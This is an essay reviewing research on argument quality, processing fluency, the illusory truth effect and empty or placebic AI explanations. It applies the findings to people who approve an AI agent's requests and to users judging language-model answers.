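Researchers usually pretest arguments by asking people to think carefully about them, then call an argument strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompts mostly unfavourable ones. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the theory's main prediction true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes him comparing the discovery that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment failed to show the effect, researchers could always conclude that the arguments had not been strong or that the readers had not been careful.

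O'Keefe's objection does not invalidate the 1981 experiment, because a pretest cannot guarantee that students will respond more to the difference between good and bad arguments when an exam is moved from ten years away to next year. But the objection does leave open what the involved students were noticing.

To find out, the 2002 study had two judges examine 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments using a standard set of critical questions, such as whether some other explanation was plausible. About 25% of the answers for the weak arguments were unfavourable, compared with 3% for the strong ones. The strong arguments were therefore better by an independent standard, but in two ways at once. Some weak arguments gave poor evidence that the exam would have the promised effect, while others promised an effect that few students would want, such as more anxiety. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The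 role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, call these dimensions argument strength and argument valence. When they asked people to rate the original arguments on both, the ratings of the strong and weak arguments differed only in valence.

The 2002 study then varied only argument strength, with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. All of them read about three benefits of an oral graduation exam, but the researchers weakened the evidence for each benefit in half the texts. One weakened passage credited the exam with a 34% rise in grades, but also mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. Students who expected to face the exam were no more persuaded by the sound version than by the flawed one. Two of the 302 positive and negative thoughts participants wrote down mentioned the flaws.

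The experiment had only 15 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect on attitudes, and only half the participants had any flaws to find. Even so, two mentions of flaws are very few. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied argument strength and valence separately (*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*) and found that texts with strong-valence arguments were more persuasive. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined the weak arguments used in published studies (*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*) and found that some concerned consequences irrelevant to the participants, while others were in effect arguments against the proposal.

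It takes little skill to reject the argument that an exam should be introduced because it will make students anxious. An approver usually has a harder job. Everyone agrees that free disk space is good, for example, but someone approving a deletion must judge whether the evidence shows that nobody needs the files. The classic experiments provide much less reassurance that people will notice flaws in such evidence, even when they care about the outcome.

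### Meta-analyses and replications

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, broadly support the model. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, found that when an issue affected outcomes people cared about, involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. When an issue touched people's values, involvement made them harder to persuade. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology. Pooling cannot fix the problem with the pretests, though, because the results still depend on the materials used in the original studies.

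The main replication dispute concerns need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that argument quality had more effect on people high in this trait than on people low in it. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the study at many sites in *Many Labs 3*. According to an entry in FORRT's replication database, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably change the size of the gap. The overall effect of argument quality comes to a Cohen's d of about 0.37, compared with nearly 0.8 in the 1981 exam experiment, but the two studies used different messages.

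Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication's procedure had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs one. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They also found the interaction, but it explained only about 2.4% of the variation left over by the other factors. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (p = 0.135).

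The effect of need for cognition is therefore probably real but small, so an organisation would gain little by choosing approvers who enjoy thinking. The size of the involvement effect remains uncertain because these replications did not vary the stakes and the original experiments on involvement were also small.

### Approving many small requests

Both dual-process models predict that a person who approves an agent's requests all day will give most of them little thought, because each request seems minor and the approver is often busy with something else. Sharing the work among several people may make this worse, since Petty and colleagues list the number of people responsible for evaluating a message among the factors likely to affect scrutiny. The approver will tend to rely on cues, such as the agent's good record, the presence of a reason, or how long and technical the reason looks.

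Relying on the agent's record is often sensible when most requests are sound. But the record is the same for every request, so an approver can't use it to work out which one to refuse.

Higher stakes should make the approver look more closely, but only if the approver knows about them. The Missouri students learned that the exam might affect them before they heard any arguments. An approver may have to read closely to discover the stakes, such as that one of the folders holds the only copy of the customer records. An interface would be closer to the conditions of the experiment if it gave the agent's reason only after showing what the action could destroy.

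Distraction makes good arguments less persuasive by blocking the favourable thoughts they would have prompted. According to Simply Psychology, it can also make bad arguments more persuasive by blocking objections. An approver who is interrupted would therefore be worse at telling sound requests from harmful ones.

Prompting people to think can help or hurt depending on how involved they already are. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved people process a message more thoroughly but disrupted the thinking of involved people. A prompt such as "Shouldn't you check the backup?" might therefore help an uninvolved approver but distract an involved one.

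### When high stakes do not help

Warning an approver that a decision is important can increase their motivation, but not their knowledge of databases. Petty and Cacioppo note that highly motivated people who lack ability may have to rely on simple cues such as the source's credibility. Simply Psychology gives the example of jurors who can't follow technical testimony and judge the expert witness by credentials or confidence. In the exam experiment, involved and uninvolved students had the same prior knowledge of the issue, so the result is weak evidence about people who lack the knowledge to judge an argument. Unlike those students, an approver who can't judge a reason may be able to refuse the request or pass it to someone who can judge it.

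People who care about a decision may also put their effort into defending the answer they prefer. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model allows for this by distinguishing relatively objective thinking from thinking biased by a person's existing attitude. Recent work suggests that the bias is strong. Participants in research by Deans-Browne and colleagues (2024) preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, and FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* records the research as a successful replication. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that the researchers checked this result by building inconsistent arguments for left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions from essentially the same sentences in a different order. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version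 that matched their politics. Participants still rated good arguments highest overall.

Knowledge of the subject may not remove this bias. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* proposed that personal stakes lead to even-handed reading only when people have few existing ideas about a topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. If that is right, the people best able to judge an agent's reason may also be more likely to have made up their minds. An engineer who has promised to finish a database migration by Friday knows what could go wrong and has good reason to read the agent's justification closely, but may want it to be right because of the deadline.

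## Ease of reading as a cue to truth, and polished machine-written text

How easy a reason is to read can sway even an approver who has no stake in the answer. Psychologists call the feeling that something is easy to read or understand processing fluency, and they usually explain its effect on belief as a mistake about the source of that feeling. Clear print, familiar words or repetition make a statement easier to take in, and the reader, not noticing the cause, treats the ease as a sign that the statement is true.

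An agent could justify deleting files by writing "nobody has used these files since March" or "no utilisation of the aforementioned files has occurred subsequent to March". Both make the same claim, and an approver would check either one against the same log. If the first seems more likely to be true, that is because of its wording.

*Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Gilbert's view implies that every justification starts with an advantage, while the fluency account limits that advantage to justifications that are easy to read.

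### Print, rhyme and repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied the colour of statements to make them easier or harder to read without changing their content. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour was easy to see. The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.13).

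Wording can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describe how people rate a familiar saying as more accurate than a new sentence that makes the same claim. That might be sensible, since a saying may have lasted because it is right. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they therefore used rhyming sayings that their participants had never heard. They made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. Participants judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The gap narrowed when the researchers cautioned them to separate the poetry from the claim. Ease of reading may not fully explain the gap, because "unmasks" is slightly odd there and a rhyme can make a sentence sound like an established proverb.

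Repetition is the best-documented source of fluency. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) distinguished two ways of measuring it. The effect size was d = 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and d = 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

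Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Many of the original papers omitted figures needed for the calculation, and the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values assumed for them.

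Repetition raised belief in both true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), and the two increases did not reliably differ. In signal detection terms, repetition mainly changes response bias. Neither paying people for accuracy nor relevant knowledge eliminates the effect, although repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

What people do when they first encounter a statement seems to matter more than warnings. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 in studies where participants judged each statement's truth at the first encounter, compared with 0.42 where they did an unrelated task and 0.47 where they just read or listened. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. An agent that attaches "no program uses these files" to dozens of requests a day is repeating a claim in much the same way. Asking the approver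 to judge whether the claim is true the first time it appears might therefore help, though the protection seems to fade after about two days. These are mostly comparisons between different studies of trivia, in which participants did not have to approve anything.

### When ease is a reasonable cue

Trusting text that is easy to read makes sense where people encounter true statements more often than false ones. There are many ways to get a fact wrong, so people see "Canberra is the capital of Australia" more often than any particular wrong answer. Familiar sentences are easier to read, so true sentences tend to be easier to read. Ease of reading, like a justification, is evidence only to the extent that it accompanies true claims more often than false ones.

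Suppose 60% of the true claims a person meets are easy to read, but only 30% of the false ones are. Ease of reading then doubles the odds that a claim is true, so a reader who would otherwise give a claim a 50% chance of being true should give it 67% if it reads easily. If a machine writes its right and wrong answers equally smoothly, ease of reading is no evidence that an answer is right. A reader who still doubles the odds out of habit will give a probability of 67% to answers that are right only half the time.

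Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn the link between ease and truth from experience. In one experiment, a learning phase changed that link, and the usual effect reversed. In another, participants learned that statements in easily visible colours tended to be false, and then became less inclined to believe statements they had seen before. So people can unlearn the link, but an approver would have to find out which polished justifications were wrong, and many bad approvals are never discovered.

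Ease of reading may also affect judgments of truth more when it is unexpected. According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, described in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, a statement seems especially true when it is easy to read after several that were hard. If this is right, a polished justification would seem more credible among clumsy ones than among other polished ones.

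### Hard-to-read fonts and irrelevant neuroscience

Making text harder to read does not seem to make people more careful, even if easy text makes them credulous. In one well-known experiment, people solved more trick maths problems when the problems were in a hard-to-read font. But in 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled its data with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. An organisation therefore has little reason to expect better decisions from a harder-to-read approval screen. This does not refute the print-contrast result, which concerned what people believed, not how hard they thought.

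Research on irrelevant technical detail bears more directly on empty justifications. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with a sentence of neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. The neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Several later studies also found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing. Others found a similar effect in different sciences, with readers preferring explanations that mentioned a more basic field than the one in question.

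Processing fluency does not obviously explain this, because jargon usually makes a text harder to read. Readers may take the technical detail as a sign of expertise, or feel that it brings the explanation closer to an underlying cause. Approvers could therefore differ in whether they are more persuaded by an agent's justification when it is plainly worded or when it mentions "orphaned inode references".

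### Smooth prose for right and wrong answers

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes polished writing as a signal that used to be hard to fake. Writing well about quantum physics took education and editing, so good prose was a rough sign that the author knew the subject. Anyone can now get such prose from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with almost no effort, whether or not the facts are right.

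In one study, 81 people without expert knowledge rated academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing on a scale from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some summaries were accurate. Others contained inventions, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty", but matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. People who saw only the text gave the inaccurate summaries an average of 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.43). One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

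Smoothness may not have caused these errors, since no participant saw a clumsy version for comparison. The topic may also have mattered. Among people who saw only the text, the accurate summary was always about quantum computing and the invented one about silk or matcha, and laypeople may find quantum computing harder to believe. Participants did use a better cue when a side panel correctly reported how much of the text had support, rating invented summaries 3.93 on average and accurate ones 8.08.

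Polished text is not always easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that model-written articles were harder to read than human ones by standard measures, and sounded slightly less certain. These readability measures mostly reflect word and sentence length, so a well-organised text can score badly and still feel easy to read.

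*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) similarly found that model-written arguments were longer and grammatically more complex than those of people with a financial incentive to persuade. The models were still more persuasive, and complexity accounted for only part of their advantage. The models became less persuasive as the experiment went on, which fits Unkelbach's idea that people can learn to discount a style.

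### How far users overestimate accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from the explanation that comes with it. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

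People greatly overestimated how often the models were correct. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), the average estimate was 77% for GPT-3.5, which had answered 55% of the questions correctly, and 75% for PaLM 2, which had answered 50% correctly.

Part of this excess comes from the choice of questions. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included an unusually large share of questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o, for example, got 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who went by the general reputation of such systems would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions cannot explain the whole excess, because GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 scored only 63% and 51% on the full set of academic questions.

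The choice of questions matters less for whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also computed the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

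calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer and which participants never saw. The last column comes from a later step, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | AUC: model | AUC: people | AUC: people, matched wording |
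|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

If the bell-curve model of signal detection holds, an AUC converts to a d' through d' = √2 × z(AUC). This gives a d' of about 0.3 to 0.4 for people reading ordinary explanations and about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader.

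Participants had little knowledge of their own to make up for this. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those same cases.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sounded more certain than the models' confidence justified. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

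### Length, detail and stated certainty

A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the model's stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones 24 to 34, and the statement of certainty alone about nine.

Short explanations produced more confidence than none, and long ones more than short ones. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it did not. But the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Many of these explanations contained real physics or history, so their content was not placebic. They still had the effect expected of a placebic explanation, because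 the model could write a comparable passage for a wrong answer.

The evidence for a difference between long and short explanations is mixed. In the earlier version of the paper, length generally made no difference for GPT-3.5, and for PaLM 2 it mattered in the least confident explanations. Processing fluency is an unlikely cause, since longer text takes more work to read. Participants may have used length as a shortcut, as unmotivated readers sometimes do, or found some of the additional reasons convincing.

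Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and tone of AI responses separately. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI response, and rated them again. Detailed responses, which contained more facts, citations and statistics, changed more minds. Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points out of 100 when the response hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral, and 13.2 when it used phrases such as "undoubtedly". Compared with hedging, only the neutral tone, which was the model's default, made people more likely to switch sides.

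Participants' accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, but the AI was always right about those claims, so the experiment cannot show whether detail would have made participants accept wrong answers as readily. *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding. Many participants trusted the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. These qualities can occur together, so the finding does not isolate the effect of ease of reading.

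AI rewriting can also change several features of a text at once. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one AI to another about a hundred times. Readers found the results more credible than the originals. An assertive text's rating, for instance, rose from 3.65 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale. A hedged text also gained credibility, but the rewriting had made it more assertive, so its smoother style may not explain the gain. Readers' intentions to act did not rise in proportion.

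*The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that deliberately persuasive wording did not increase trust, perhaps because it made the text look promotional. None of these experiments was a clean test of processing fluency, which would change only how hard the sentences are to read, while holding the facts, length and stated certainty constant, for both correct and incorrect answers.

Unlike ease of reading and length, stated certainty is a claim that can be informative. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people's confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". But the changes in wording affected more than tone, since one short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct.

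To test whether such statements could help, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Discrimination improved for all three models (last column of the table). However, the researchers had chosen the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to work well on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 over all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.694 for the chosen cut-offs and 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

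Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. But an approver who learns that an agent is unsure about a deletion can refuse it.

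## Experiments that give users empty AI explanations

Most of the explanations in those experiments contained real facts, so the results cannot show how far readers responded to the facts and how far to having an explanation at all. Researchers can separate the two with a placebo control, as in medicine. One group sees only the AI's recommendation, another also sees an empty explanation, and another sees a real explanation instead. The 1978 copier experiment used the same three groups. For any outcome, such as the share of recommendations that people accept,

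real − none = (empty − none) + (real − empty).

Comparing empty explanations with no explanation shows the effect of having text in the form of a reason, and comparing real explanations with empty ones shows the effect of the content. Without the empty explanation, researchers can measure only the combined effect. If a real explanation raises acceptance from 60% to 75%, its designer will probably credit the content, even though an empty sentence might have raised acceptance to 73%.

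Empty explanations are imperfect placebos because readers, unlike patients given a sugar pill, may notice that an explanation is empty and trust the system less. An empty explanation can therefore do worse than none, and comparing a real explanation with it then overstates the value of the real one's content. Ideally, the empty explanation would also match the real one in length and layout and contain no claims, but several experiments don't meet these conditions.

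Tests of empty explanations give every group the AI's output and vary only the reason given for it. This differs from testing a sham AI, as *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) did. In that study, people expected to do better at a task when they thought an AI was helping them, but their ratings afterwards were no different.

### The diet app

Eiband and colleagues believed theirs was the first experiment to test empty explanations in an intelligent system. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and would rather eat something else, as long as this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Four of the ten people who saw empty explanations chose the salad, as did four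 of the ten who saw real ones. None of the ten who saw no explanation chose it.

In these results, the content of the explanation made no difference. Even the evidence that having an explanation mattered is weak, because the gap was only four people between two groups of ten (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.09).

The supposedly empty explanation also gave users information relevant to their choice. It said they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The "since" clause is placebic, but the promise of the best result matters because the mother's dislike of salad was supposed to count only if she lost little by avoiding it. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. Those who saw no explanation knew that the app recommended the salad, but they were not promised a better result.

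Under Eiband and colleagues' definition, a placebic explanation can reveal nothing new about the algorithm and still tell users something relevant to their decision. A better-controlled test would make the same promise to all three groups and vary only the reason given for it.

The real explanations also included how certain the system was. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they did so because the certainty was high, so the equal count of four in the other group may have a different cause.

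The gap in stated trust was larger. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. A gap as large as two against nine would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.005), but this was one of several questions, and the app's promise could have affected these answers too.

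### Trust and satisfaction

Later experiments did not reproduce this rise in trust. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a maths website that recommended exercises. Some pupils read only that Wiski recommended an exercise. Others also read a reason, "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The rest saw a real explanation, with a statement that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts it would take and a chart of how many their peers had needed.

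After five exercises, pupils who had seen real explanations scored higher on a combined measure of trust than either of the other groups. Trust did not differ significantly between pupils who saw the empty explanation and those who saw none, and pupils who saw the empty one gave the lowest median ratings for the site's competence and integrity. Some noticed that it was empty, and one complained that "Wiski just says calculated by the algorithm". Another was content: "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm."

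With about a dozen pupils in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, the researchers advised against Eiband and colleagues' suggestion to use empty explanations as placeholders until a system knows enough about a new user to give real ones. They thought such placeholders might make the system seem less honest.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that a poor explanation can be worse than none. They showed 60 students 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog". Some students also saw highlighted areas that supposedly explained each label. The highlights marked either distinguishing features, such as ears and snouts, or patches of background and nondescript fur. The system was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest.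 Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly.

Students who saw the odd highlights expected more mistakes from the system than the other students did, even though it had been just as accurate for them. Students who saw sensible highlights expected no fewer mistakes than those who saw no highlights.

The researchers called the odd highlights "weak" explanations. A highlighted patch of grass suggests that the system identifies dogs by their surroundings, which is a good reason to doubt its answers on new pictures. The explanation therefore isn't empty, although researchers sometimes cite this result as evidence about placebos. People noticed that the highlight was a bad reason, just as they did with "I don't want to wait" at the copier.

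Two experiments by the same team tested whether empty explanations satisfy people. In the Social Security study, Shymanski and colleagues told some participants that "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". They told others that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments, a rule participants could apply again. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online workers in a similar way. For one move, the empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and the useful one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

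| | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security: average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Chess: score in practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess: score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

Participants took both tests without help, and those who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those who had seen empty ones. Neither study found a significant difference in error or score between useful explanations and none. In the Social Security test, the average error with useful explanations was 0.53 years lower than with empty ones but only 0.35 years lower than with none, because the group with empty explanations did slightly worse than the group with none. That slight difference could easily be chance, but it shows how the choice of control group can make the content of an explanation look more or less effective.

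The evidence that empty explanations satisfy people as much as useful ones is limited. The Social Security study measured satisfaction with the practice session and with the AI agent, and how well people thought the explanations had helped them. Shymanski and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which check whether two averages are close enough to count as the same. They found equivalence only for satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.048). For the other two measures, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. The chess study found no significant differences in satisfaction, but it had only about 30 people in each group and did not test for equivalence.

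Neither study found that people were more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none. The chess paper's abstract still states that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality. A simpler reading is that explanations hardly affected the questionnaire ratings. In the Social Security study, satisfaction with the practice session was more closely related to how well people did in the test (the correlation with their error was −0.39). The equal ratings are therefore good evidence that satisfaction surveys cannot pick out useful explanations, but they are poor evidence that empty explanations raise satisfaction.

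Who gives the explanation may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu (2021) in which empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. These results fit better with the idea that people at the copier were being polite to a stranger than with the idea that they were following a script in which any reason will do.

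### Acceptance

In the Wiski experiment, pupils given empty explanations accepted more of the site's recommendations than pupils given none, but did not trust the site more. A randomly chosen pupil from the first group had about a 73% chance of having accepted more than one from the second. Ooge and colleagues report a p of 0.039 from a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and they had no obvious reason to rule out a fall, since they mention earlier work in which meaningless explanations backfired. Pupils who rejected a recommendation went back to a list that labelled each exercise easy, average or hard. The researchers suggest that those without an explanation may have preferred the list because the labels gave them a reason to choose.

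The chess study may show the same effect. During practice, the agent recommended the best move after a mistake. People who also saw an empty explanation solved the puzzles faster and with fewer moves than people who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.024), possibly because they followed the advice more readily. But when the agent gave an explanation, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment. The blur may have caused the difference by drawing attention to the recommended move.

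Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI that was right exactly half the time. Half the participants also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these participants followed the AI's suggestions, yet they reported trusting it more.

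These "bogus" explanations made specific claims about a song's theme or tempo that a reader could disagree with, so they were not empty. The groups also differed before they saw any predictions. The people who would later see explanations took longer to answer and got 70% right, compared with 63% for the others, so they had less reason to defer to the AI. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

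Explanations can also affect different people in opposite ways, which an average can hide. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 people blurred photographs with an AI's label. An empty explanation read "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", while a real one mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. People who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, agreed more with the label when it came without an explanation. These traits changed the effect of empty and real explanations by similar amounts, which suggests that these people were reacting more to the presence of extra text than to its content.

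Shymanski and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that empty explanations strongly increased agreement, but Pias and colleagues report no such overall effect. Pias and colleagues also analyse the 48 photographs that the AI labelled correctly together with the 12 that it got wrong, so their analysis cannot show whether participants' ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones changed.

Professionals may like explanations without acting on them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a scheduling tool on 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital. Each participant accepted or declined six proposed shift changes with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing". Of the 49 coded comments about explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. But participants accepted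 an average of 4.50 changes with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions was almost the same (5.75 and 5.69 out of 7). With 16 participants, the study could have missed a difference of nearly one accepted proposal out of six.

Participants' decisions did not show a difference, but they spent more of their viewing time on the advice when it came with an explanation. Eye-tracking glasses recorded a rise in the median share of time spent on the advice from 18.8% to 23.7%, and a fall in the share spent on the schedule from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues concluded that people had read the explanation instead of checking the schedule, and likened this to the effect of placebic explanations.

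That is plausible, and worrying if it is right, but any extra text takes up viewing time, and the study had no empty explanation for comparison. "Reduction of overstaffing" also identifies the problem the change is meant to solve. The schedule showed how many nurses were on each shift, so a manager who knew to look for overstaffing might have needed less time to check it.

### Language models as readers

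In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of placebo, a real explanation of the wrong case. A statistical model forecast a household's electricity consumption for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two language models since surpassed by newer ones, then wrote explanations of the forecasts. The same two models, rather than human participants, estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

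Every judge saw the forecast, the data behind it, the model's general accuracy, and how much each input had contributed. Some also saw the explanation for that week, and others saw one for a different week.

| | No explanation | Another week's explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct estimates | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.479 |
| Confidence, both judges | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
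| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |

The differences in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance. Confidence rose by 0.14 with the real explanation and by 0.09 with another week's explanation. Lukassen and colleagues concluded that the increase came from the presence of text and not its content.

The evidence for this is weak. The increase with the wrong week's explanation was borderline (p = 0.051). The difference between real and wrong explanations was not significant either (p = 0.12), but that does not show that they had the same effect. Of the two judges, DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with the real explanation as with the wrong one, while GPT-4o's rose only with the wrong one. In another experiment with the same task and information, the increase in confidence with real explanations compared with none was not significant (p = 0.62).

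An explanation of the wrong week is also not empty, because it describes figures that do not match those in front of the judge. Shymanski and colleagues argue that random or misleading explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline for this reason. However, they make the test more demanding in one respect, because a reader who checked the text against the data should have become less confident. On average, these judges did not become less confident.

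A further experiment by Lukassen and colleagues gives a clearer result, though it had no placebo. The researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that they were wrong for the season, which made the forecasts unreliable, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them, an effect the researchers describe as false reassurance.

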